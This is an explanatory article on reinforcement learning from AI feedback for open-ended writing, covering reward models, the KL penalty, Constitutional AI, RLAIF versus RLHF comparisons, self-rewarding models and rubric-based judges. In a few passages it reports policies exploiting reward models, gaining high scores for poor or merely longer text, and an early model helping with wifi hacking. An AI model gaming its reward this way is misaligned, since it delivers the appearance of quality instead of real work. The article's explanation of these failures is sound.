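# AI feedback as a substitute for human preference labels in open-ended generation

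## How preference labels train a language model, and why a model might supply them

AI feedback is the practice of training one language model on another model's judgements. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time predicting what comes next. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers tune it further to make its answers more useful. Much of this tuning requires judgements about which of two answers is better. At first, paid workers made these judgements, and the method that uses them is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a model makes the judgements instead, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

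Such judgements matter most in open-ended generation, which covers stories, poems, greetings, essays, advice and other writing tasks with many acceptable answers and no answer key. A program can check a sum against the right number or run code against its tests, but there is no equivalent check for a poem. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. One rhymes throughout and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart, while the other is looser and treats the goldfish's supposed three-second memory as a reason for cheer. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and readers will differ over which they prefer.

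Older automatic measures such as BLEU count how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to write stories, notes that such counts miss coherence and originality. A good poem, for example, may share almost no phrases with the reference. Having no check at all is also a problem, because models optimised without a reliable verifier tend to write fluent but low-quality text, now called "AI slop", according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026).

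A reader who cannot write a good poem, or explain what makes one good, can often still tell which of two poems is better. RLHF relies on such comparisons.

### From a comparison to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the standard pipeline into three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the language model learns to imitate example answers. The second stage uses comparisons between answers to train a scoring model, and the third trains the language model to write answers that score well.

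Suppose the prompt asks for a short birthday greeting to a colleague. The fine-tuned model writes two, A and B, and a rater picks A. The record that A beat B for this prompt is a preference label. The label is only relative, so both greetings may be dull. Some developers ask raters for more than a choice. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, running from "A much better" to "B much better". Training still used only which response the rater preferred, not how strongly.

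The developers then build a reward model. They take a pretrained language model, remove the last layer, which predicts words, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. What ties these numbers to the labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If greeting A scores 1.5 and greeting B scores 0.5, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that A wins about 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores would not change it, and a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

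Fitting the reward model means adjusting it so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training lowers the total loss over the whole dataset, which widens the gap between two responses' scores when raters agree with the model's ranking and narrows or reverses it when they disagree.

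All this assumes that everyone's choices reflect one hidden scale of quality. Lambert objects that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the question, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues describe a partial fix that multiplies the gap by a reliability factor for each rater. For a rater with a factor of 0.5, the 73% above drops to 62%. This suits a careless rater better than one with different taste, because no positive factor changes which answer ranks higher.

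### Training the policy on the scores

In the third stage the language model becomes the policy, the model that training changes. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus β times the distance from the starting model:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

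Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the policy, and π₀ is the model it started from, usually the fine-tuned one. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over the prompts and the answers π generates for them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π₀. It is the average, over answers generated by π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. The developers choose β, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

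The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. It learned from answers like those the starting model writes, and its scores are least reliable on text unlike its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward such text and get high scores for poor writing.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much β matters. Under the ideal policy, each answer's probability equals its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers' rewards differ by 1, the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other rise from their starting value by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. When β is small, a small difference in reward can therefore greatly change how often the policy writes each answer.

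Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method for training a policy to earn higher rewards. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average, so rewards of 2, 5 and 8 become −3, 0 and +3. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Because GRPO uses the group's average as its estimate of the expected reward, it doesn't need the second network that an older method, proximal policy optimisation, uses to make that estimate.

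The scores can come from pointwise scoring, where a judge gives a single text a mark such as 4 out of 5, or from pairwise comparison, where a judge picks the better of two texts. According to Lambert's lecture, almost everyone trains reward models on pairwise choices and keeps the marks as extra data, though developers can also turn marks into pairs by matching a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. GRPO needs a number for every answer. A reward model or pointwise judge gives one directly, but developers must first convert pairwise verdicts into numbers, for instance by counting how many others in its group each answer beats.

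### Putting a model in the rater's place

RLAIF modifies RLHF by replacing P_human(A beats B | x), the probability that a human rater prefers A to B for prompt x, with P_AI(A beats B | x), the probability that a chosen model does. The loss, the penalty and the training algorithm can all stay the same. The influential early case was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and which gives the labelling model written principles to follow. Liu and colleagues note that the substitution leaves open how closely the model's judgement matches people's and how its bias affects everything trained downstream.

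The most obvious reason to use a model is that its labels cost less. In the textbook's chapter on synthetic data, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10, and that of a model's label at less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels would cost at least $100,000 from humans and less than $1,000 from a model.

Time matters too, partly because labels work best on answers from the model now in training or a close relative, so each round of training needs new ones. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor, at around $500,000, in which labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer expects to throw out a good part of the early batches while the two sides settle the instructions. A model can label the same answers the day they are written, and at a volume no human workforce could match. A GRPO run of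 1,000 steps that samples eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step needs 512,000 scores during training.

Consistency is also an argument for using model labels, though a weaker one. Lambert considers models from GPT-4 onwards far more consistent graders than earlier ones, but the same chapter cites work that found language models to be inconsistent evaluators.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard for judging AI labels. *Rewarding Creativity* points to low agreement among people who evaluate creative writing, even though the field treats their judgments as the gold standard. Some of that disagreement reflects differences in taste, and some comes from inattention. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the people who produce preference labels are mostly paid annotators in managed production systems. Reports of high daily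 quotas and strain come mainly from content moderation, a related job, so it is uncertain how much haste harms preference labels.

Human raters also have systematic biases. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, answers that flatter or agree with the user, and answers with strong opening lines. A confident tone can also sway a rater who has no time to check the content.

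### Random and systematic error

A rule of thumb from early debates over RLAIF holds that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have the reverse. Lambert calls it colloquial in *Lecture 7* of the same course, and it understates human bias, since people favor long and flattering answers. But the distinction between noise and bias is sound, and an invented example with round numbers illustrates it.

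Suppose two labellers judge the same 1,000 pairs of texts. One text in each pair is clearly better, and in exactly half the pairs the better text is also longer. The first labeller gets 30% of the pairs wrong at random. The second gets only 10% wrong, but always by choosing the longer text.

| Labeller | Wrong labels | Wins for the better text | Wins for the longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
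| 30% wrong, at random | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| 10% wrong, always towards length | 100 | 900 | 600 |

The random labeller's 300 errors cancel out because about 150 favour the longer text and 150 the shorter. The labeller still picks the better text 70% of the time. When careful readers disagree and would prefer A with probability p, the random labeller picks A with probability 0.3 + 0.4p, which is above one half whenever p is. The errors therefore shrink the reward gaps without changing which text gets the higher reward.

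The second labeller is more accurate than the first, at 90% against 70%, but its labels wrongly teach the reward model that longer text is better. It prefers the longer text in 600 of the 1,000 pairs. A reward model that took only length into account would score the longer text higher by ln(600/400), or about 0.41. A real reward model uses more than length, but it will still learn to reward length, because the labeller picks the better text in all 500 pairs where it is longer and in only 400 of the 500 where it is shorter. The penalised objective then magnifies the error. With a gap of 0.41 and β = 0.1, if the starting model was equally likely to write a long answer and a short one, the trained policy is about 58 times as likely to write the long one.

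Random labelling errors do less harm than systematic ones, and experiments broadly show that training tolerates them, within limits. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a reward model trained on human-rated data with a quarter of the labels corrupted at random. The model still picked the better answer 80% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and fell to 53%, close to guessing, only when all the labels were random. Evidence from mathematics, where a checker supplies the reward, is more mixed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a run in which the model Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths test with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 76% with clean rewards. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with 30% flipped, where theory predicts only slower learning. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found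 no safe level of error, with measurable losses once 20–30% of the annotations were wrong.

Real errors are seldom as easy to classify as those in the table. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes that wrong labels cluster on ambiguous prompts, whether people or models supplied them, and most open-ended writing prompts are ambiguous. People can also introduce systematic errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a hypothetical case in which strain shifts a fifth of all annotations by 15 percentage points towards one style of answer. The overall preference for that style rises only from 50% to 53%, a reward gap of 0.12, but at β = 0.1 the odds of that style more than triple. Nobody has yet measured such an effect in preference data.

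Collecting more labels reduces random error but not a bias common to all the labels. With ten times as many pairs, the proportion in which the random labeller prefers the longer text would settle closer to 50%, and the second labeller's would settle closer to 60%. Different raters have different biases, some of which cancel out, but when a single model labels every pair, any bias it has affects all the labels. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training on noisy rewards, warns for this reason that AI-generated labels can introduce systematic bias rather than just random noise.

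## How a model labels pairs and how a reward model is trained on the labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced AI feedback in a method for training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers still judged which of two answers was more helpful, but a language model judged which was less harmful.

### Critique, revision and choice under a principle

The researchers started with a model that RLHF had already made so helpful that it complied with harmful requests. They gave it prompts designed to provoke bad answers. One prompt asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the same model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer, it advised against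 hacking the wifi.

The model repeated this cycle of critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a model had generated the rest. Each cycle used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

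The second stage used preference labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate labelling model then received the conversation, one of 16 principles, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". One principle asked for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers took the probabilities the labelling model gave to (A) and (B), rescaled them to add up to one, and used them as the label. They drew a new principle for each comparison and found that this made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout.

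"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a single reward model trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF. People supplied the principles, a few worked examples for the labelling model, many of the prompts and every helpfulness label.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but the test instructions somewhat favoured it. The workers who had labelled the older data tended to prefer evasive answers, such as a flat refusal to discuss a topic. For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that engaged with the question and explained any objection. This penalised the model trained on human labels for the evasiveness it had learned from them. Still, the change in instructions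 illustrates an advantage of written principles, which researchers can revise in a few minutes. To change the preferences recorded in 100,000 human labels, they would have to collect the labels again.

Harmlessness is also fairly easy to describe in a sentence. Helpfulness is closer to what makes an essay or a piece of advice good, and in 2022 Anthropic still used human labels for it.

### From two probabilities to a soft label

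Google researchers then tried AI labels for helpfulness too. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one set of policies on human labels and another on AI labels for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The AI labeller was PaLM 2 L, the large version of a Google model now several generations old, and the policies were the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

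For each pair, the prompt contained instructions, the post or conversation, and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2. In the standard set-up for summaries, the labeller first generated an explanation of its reasoning. The prompt then ended with "Preferred Summary=", and the researchers recorded the probabilities that the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be "1" or "2". Dividing each probability by their sum gives a soft label, which records the strength of the preference, whereas a hard label records only which answer had the higher probability.

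The order of the answers can change which one the model prefers. When the researchers swapped the two summaries and asked again, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 XS did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. The researchers therefore labelled every pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

Here is an invented example with two birthday greetings, A and B.

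| Display order | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Share going to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 |
| B shown first | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.45 |

The probabilities in a row add up to less than one because the labeller gives some probability to other tokens. This labeller picks whichever greeting comes first, so a hard label would depend entirely on the order. But it favours A much more strongly when A is first than it favours B when B is first. Averaging over the two orders keeps that information and gives a soft label of 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B.

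The reward model's loss changes only slightly. With a soft label q for A, and p as the reward model's predicted probability that A wins, the loss for the pair is

−q · ln(p) − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p equals q. For the two greetings, that means a gap of ln(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51, between the scores of A and B. A gap of 3 raises the loss from 0.66 to 1.17. With a hard label for A, the same gap of 3 would give a loss of 0.05, and a wider gap would lower it further. Soft labels therefore stop the reward model from learning large differences between answers that the labeller rated nearly equal.

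Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. When the labeller reasoned in writing first, however, its reasoning usually named the winner, so the probability of the winning letter was then close to 1 even when the two responses were nearly as good as each other. As a crude fix, they lowered any probability above 60% to 60% and raised any below 40% to 40%. Lowering a label from 0.99 to 0.6 reduces the reward gap it calls for from 4.6 to 0.41. Without this limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme answers.

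If a labeller gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, averaging the two orders yields exactly 50%, and the pair gives the reward model no information about which answer is better. More recent methods often discard such pairs. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which covers subjective tasks such as role-playing, a judge compares each pair in both orders, and ties are excluded from training.

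### What the comparison with human labels found

Human raters compared the trained policies with each other and with the fine-tuned model they were trained from. Both kinds of reinforcement learning made the answers longer, and readers often prefer longer ones, so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would have been if the answers had been the same length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
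|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Policies trained on AI labels and on human labels did about equally well on both tasks. For summaries, correcting for length removes more than half of the apparent gain over the starting model with either kind of label. In harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

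A reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. The policies trained with human and AI labels did equally well, although their reward models differed in accuracy. On held-out human preferences for summaries, the reward model trained on human labels picked the preferred summary 79% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76% and 68%. Part of this gap is expected because the test labels came from the same pool of people as the human training labels. That is less likely to explain the result of a second experiment, which compared two prompts for the AI labeller. The more detailed prompt, which also asked for reasoning, produced labels that agreed with people slightly more often (78% against 76%). Raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time, but its reward model was less accurate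 (74% against 78%).

The researchers measured the labeller's 78% agreement with human raters only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident. Those pairs are easier, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 73–77% at which human raters agree with one another on this dataset.

They estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, for two passes that each read about 830 tokens and write 61. They estimate $0.67 for a human label, based on 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words. By Lambert's 2026 prices, that elevenfold difference has grown to more than a hundredfold. Combining the AI labels with the human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone.

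These experiments remain a standard reference for the claim that AI labels can replace human ones. In 2026 Liu and colleagues still described the evidence in terms of summarisation and dialogue. A labeller can check a summary against its source text but has no such text for a story, so the results do not settle whether the substitution works as well for fiction or poetry. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, of human preferences among Reddit answers, and found no meaningful improvement from either kind of label after correcting for length.

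### When the policy labels its own answers

The model that writes the answers can also grade them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B do both. They hoped that its grading would improve along with its writing, whereas an ordinary reward model stays fixed while the policy changes.

The researchers started with human data, fine-tuning the model in one round on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they took prompts for which people had already ranked several answers. An early version of the model wrote a justification and a score out of 5 for each answer, and the researchers kept only the gradings whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking.

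After that, the loop ran without new human labels. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and graded each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair, unless those scores were equal. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

Training on these pairs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. It relies on the exact solution to the penalised objective, which gives the ideal policy's probabilities in terms of the rewards. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward:

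r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. The policy's probabilities can therefore replace the reward model's scores, and training adjusts them until they predict the labels. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of greeting A and halved that of greeting B. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × ln(4), or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that A is preferred.

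The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 10% before self-labelling to 15% after the first round and 20% after the second. On held-out human rankings, the model ordered pairs of answers as humans had 79% of the time before self-labelling and 82% afterwards. A version trained without the 1,630 grading examples, which had been filtered using human rankings, did so only 65% of the time, so those examples improved the model's grading far more than self-labelling did.

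Two details limit what this means for open-ended writing. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the higher win rate. Under the grading prompt, an answer could also earn the fourth point only if it was "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". That criterion is reasonable for advice, but it would count against most good poems.

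Later work dropped the grading prompt. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current model, so the loop needs no outside judgement. The paper cites experiments in which this reward beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, where a high-probability answer is often correct. This probably does not carry over to fiction, since the highest-probability story for a prompt is likely to be conventional.

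### Does the gain come from a stronger labeller?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute raised the main objection to these results in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). Many open models of the time had first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preference labels from GPT-4, a better model. The second step helped, and developers credited AI feedback. The researchers suspected that the improvement came simply from using GPT-4, and that imitating its answers would have helped as much.

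They tested this on several open models, using the same prompts throughout. One version of each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. A second imitated GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of them and was then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the rest. A third imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and received no preference labels.

Models trained to imitate GPT-3.5 improved when they were also trained on preference labels, generally by more than ten percentage points in win rate. But models that only imitated GPT-4 did at least as well in every case. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The results followed the same pattern when Claude replaced GPT-4.

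The result is surprising because the set-up seemed to favour preference training. GPT-4, not human readers, judged the final answers, using the same prompt it had used to label the training pairs. The preference-trained models had therefore been trained on the same criteria used to test them. However, the imitators wrote like GPT-4, which may have biased its judgements in their favour.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem with 100 possible answers. A weak student mostly gives answers around the 40th percentile of quality, and a strong teacher's are around the 80th. Preference labels on the student's own answers move it towards the best of them, but these are rarely as good as the teacher's. Imitating the teacher gets the student further, even though the teacher is imperfect. They limit the claim to AI feedback. People find it much easier to choose between two essays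 than to write a good one, so human preferences can contain more information than human examples. A language model can even need more compute to label a pair than to write an answer, because it has to read both candidates.

A stronger labeller does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues had already found a gain with a labeller the same size as the policy. They repeated the summarisation experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. Raters preferred the new policy to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large labeller was used, and the difference was not statistically significant. After correction for length, both figures were 59%.

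The small labeller did surprisingly well, given that it agreed with human raters on only 63% of pairs and was badly biased by position. Averaging over both orders probably helped, because it turned many position-driven labels into near-ties, which weaken the training signal without pushing it in the wrong direction.

This weakens the simplest form of the objection but doesn't rule out another. The starting model had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, which were not very good. Raters preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the large labeller to these 79% of the time. Perhaps PaLM 2 XS could already write better summaries than the ones it had learned to imitate, and the labels only restored that ability. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on PaLM 2 XS's own summaries would test this, but that control is missing.

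A further experiment by the same researchers comes closer to answering this. For helpful dialogue, they used the same model as starting policy and labeller, and did no fine-tuning on human examples for the task. Instead of training a reward model, they had the labeller score each answer from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the labeller gave 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score was 7.1, which the researchers then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Raters preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66% of the time. Imitation cannot explain this, because a model that imitates its own answers does not change. For summaries, direct scores from the small labeller worked better than a reward model trained on its labels. This is probably because some information is lost in training the reward model, and because the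 reward model learned only from the starting policy's answers, while the policy's answers change during training.

The self-rewarding experiments support the same conclusion, with the reservation about length. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only the highest-scoring answers to the fine-tuning data. This did not help, whereas training on pairs of good and bad answers did. The unsuccessful method resembles rejection sampling, which Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, describes as generating several answers, keeping the best and fine-tuning on it. The contrast between a good and a bad answer therefore seems to provide information that the good answer alone does not.

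*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can succeed even when the preferred answer in each pair is weak, because the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a weak model on labelled data, then uses it to label a much larger unlabelled set.

The objection now serves mostly as practical advice. A developer with access to a better model should first try imitating that model's writing, and should attribute to AI feedback only the improvements beyond what imitation achieves. For developers with no better model to imitate, such as the leading laboratories, the evidence that a model can improve by training on its own judgements matters more. All of that evidence concerns summaries and general assistance.

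### Scalar and generative reward models

Most reward models so far have been scalar, meaning they return only a number for each answer. Lee and colleagues note that training such a model on AI labels amounts to distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a large one. The small model takes little compute to run, since it reads each answer once and generates no text. But a developer cannot tell from a story's score of 1.5 whether it reflects the plot, the prose or merely the length.

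A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts words, which a scalar model lacks. It usually takes a prompt and two answers, writes an explanation and ends with a verdict such as "A". Training still requires a numerical score, and there are several ways to get one. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes using the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the verdict token. If the model assigns "A" a probability of 0.9 and "B" 0.1, their scores are −0.11 and −2.30. But Bai and colleagues found that written reasoning tends to push such probabilities towards 0 or 1.

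The instructions can be very brief. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy's prompt asks for an original short story that directly answers a given creative-writing prompt. The reward model sees this prompt and two stories, and decides which "better fulfills the instruction". The instructions don't mention character, style or surprise, so the reward model's criteria for good fiction have to come from its training.

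Other designs have the model state its criteria before it judges. The reward model in *UniCreative* (2026) writes a set of criteria for each request before it compares the two texts, so a comic limerick and a ghost story can be judged on different criteria. In *RightDiff* (2026), the model lists the differences between the two answers, derives criteria from them, judges the answers on each criterion and then reaches a verdict. Training rewards it for finding the right differences as well as for choosing the right winner.

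The extra reward addresses the problem that a model can write bad reasons for a good verdict. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the labeller had to choose between two summaries of a post about a long-distance relationship. One of its reasons for choosing the second was a false claim that the first said the girlfriend had graduated from college. Checking only the verdict would have missed this mistake. *RightDiff* cites two 2026 studies that propose directly supervising whether a reward model's reasons are correct.

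*UniCreative* gives two main arguments for pairwise generative models in creative writing. The first is that comparing two texts is easier than marking one, because a mark also reflects how hard the prompt was. The second is that a model that reasons about the particular request should be less likely to favour a text just because it is long. The first argument is sound against marks out of ten but weaker against a scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also learns from pairs written for the same prompt. The second is uncertain, because a pairwise judge can favour long texts too. The role-playing method that drops ties also uses pairwise verdicts, and its designers still thought it necessary to give the largest reward to the shortest winning answer.

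### Building reward models for stories

The hard part of building a reward model for stories is getting enough good pairs. *StoryAlign* (2026) collects about 100,000 automatically to train a model called StoryReward. Roughly 6,000 of the pairs are human-written stories with similar themes, styles and subjects, left after a filter removed pairs with very little reader engagement.

To get more labelled pairs, the researchers first paired human stories with machine-written ones and labelled the human story as better. The reward model learned this task quickly but performed poorly. The researchers don't explain further, but the model may have learned to recognise machine prose, which is easier than recognising a good story. They then had a model write both stories in each pair, using a human-written continuation as a guide for one of them, and labelled the guided story as better. No person or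 model judges these pairs, because the label follows from how the stories were made. The method depends on guided stories being better, which the researchers checked on only 20 pairs.

For *Rewarding Creativity*, a paper from Alibaba, professional screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of story continuations but recorded only their choices. The researchers also needed explanations to teach a generative reward model to reason, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, analyse each pair in both orders. They kept an explanation only if Gemini chose the same story both times and the screenwriter had chosen it too. About 1,400 pairs passed, which means that on about two thirds of the pairs, Gemini either changed its choice when the order changed or disagreed with the screenwriter.

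The reward model first learned to imitate the explanations that passed the filter. It then trained with GRPO on the pairs that had failed, for which the screenwriters' choices were still available, and on new pairs without human labels. For the new pairs, several strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, had to agree whichever order the pair was shown in. This removes position bias and the quirks of any single model, but any preference the models all share remains in the labels.

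During this stage the reward model wrote several analyses of each pair and received +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. The researchers adjusted these rewards for the model's confidence, which they estimated from how evenly it spread its probability over possible next tokens. They multiplied the reward by 1.5 for confident mistakes and hesitant correct verdicts, and by 0.5 for confident correct verdicts, which concentrated training on what the model had not yet learned.

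The finished generative model agreed with screenwriters on 68% of test pairs, against 54% for a scalar model of the same size. The researchers then trained two policies by the same procedure, one with each reward model. Human evaluators preferred the stories from the policy trained with the generative model, with a win rate of 63%.

The stronger-labeller objection could apply here too, because the generative model had learned from Gemini's explanations and the scalar model had not. But imitating Gemini cannot fully explain the result, since the finished model agreed with the screenwriters more often than Gemini did. The difference plausibly comes from the human choices, which were used first to filter Gemini's reasoning and then as a training target.

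To turn the verdicts into a reward for each story, the researchers picked one story at random from each group written for the same prompt and compared the others with it. A story that beat this reference got +1, and one that lost got −1. With eight stories, this takes 7 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but the rewards are coarser. If the reference happens to be the worst of the eight, the other seven all receive +1, and the policy gets no signal about which of them is best.

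## Judges that score against written principles and rubrics

A developer can also skip the reward model and have a prompted judge score each answer while the policy trains. Lee and colleagues did this by using a language model's scores from 1 to 10 directly as the reward. The developer doesn't have to train a reward model or collect labels, and can change what the policy learns by editing the judge's prompt. However, a general language model has to read every answer at every step, which takes more compute than running a small scalar model. The reward will also be poor if the prompt describes good writing poorly.

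### From shared principles to a rubric for each prompt

The shortest kind of description is a list of principles that applies to every prompt. Constitutional AI used such a list, but to produce labels for a reward model rather than scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed list with items such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. A fixed list is quick to write, but an item such as concision matters more for an email than for a ghost story.

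A rubric for a whole task can be more specific. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used the same grading prompt for 1,000-word short stories on 500 suggested topics. Such a rubric can include criteria for character and pacing, which would make no sense for an email, but not criteria that only one of the 500 topics calls for.

The annotators for *RubricBench* (2026) wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, made up of two to ten yes-or-no questions that each covered a single requirement. They worked from the instruction without seeing any answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to an answer they already liked. They could include requirements that the prompt only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes for a walking tour for elderly people.

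Writing rubrics by hand for thousands of training prompts would be slow, so a model usually writes them. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each training prompt before the policy had produced any answers. Every answer to a prompt is then judged by the same criteria, whereas a judge that chose new criteria each time might score one story on its plot and the next on its prose.

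*Writer-R1* (2026) also adds the rubric to the writing prompt, so the policy has the criteria before it starts writing. Each rubric dimension describes the writing that belongs in each of several score bands. The rubrics separate required properties from optional choices of style, so that stories with different structures can satisfy the same rubric.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Let w_j be the weight of criterion j, and let c_j be 1 if the judge decides that an answer satisfies it and 0 if not. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

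r(x, y) = (Σ w_j · c_j) / (Σ w_j)

Some criteria describe faults, and for these c_j is 1 when the answer avoids the fault. The reward is the weight of the wanted features the answer has plus the weight of the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight. It lies between 0 and 1, so longer rubrics don't produce larger rewards.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In an invented example with those weights, the prompt asks for a story of under 300 words about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work.

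In story A, the keeper climbs the spiral stair and disobeys an order to put out the lamp at midnight, and a late fishing boat gets home safely. The beam crosses the kitchen wall in the first line and again in the last, and the keeper understands that some lights never go out. In story B, the keeper winds the lens, wipes salt off the glass and fills in the log for ships that stopped coming years ago, and the last entry records the taxi.

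| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes place on the keeper's last night at work (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The keeper makes a choice that has a consequence (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Has at least two physical details of a lighthouse (important) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| The last line returns to an image from the opening (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids ending on a stated moral (pitfall) | 0.9 | No | Yes |
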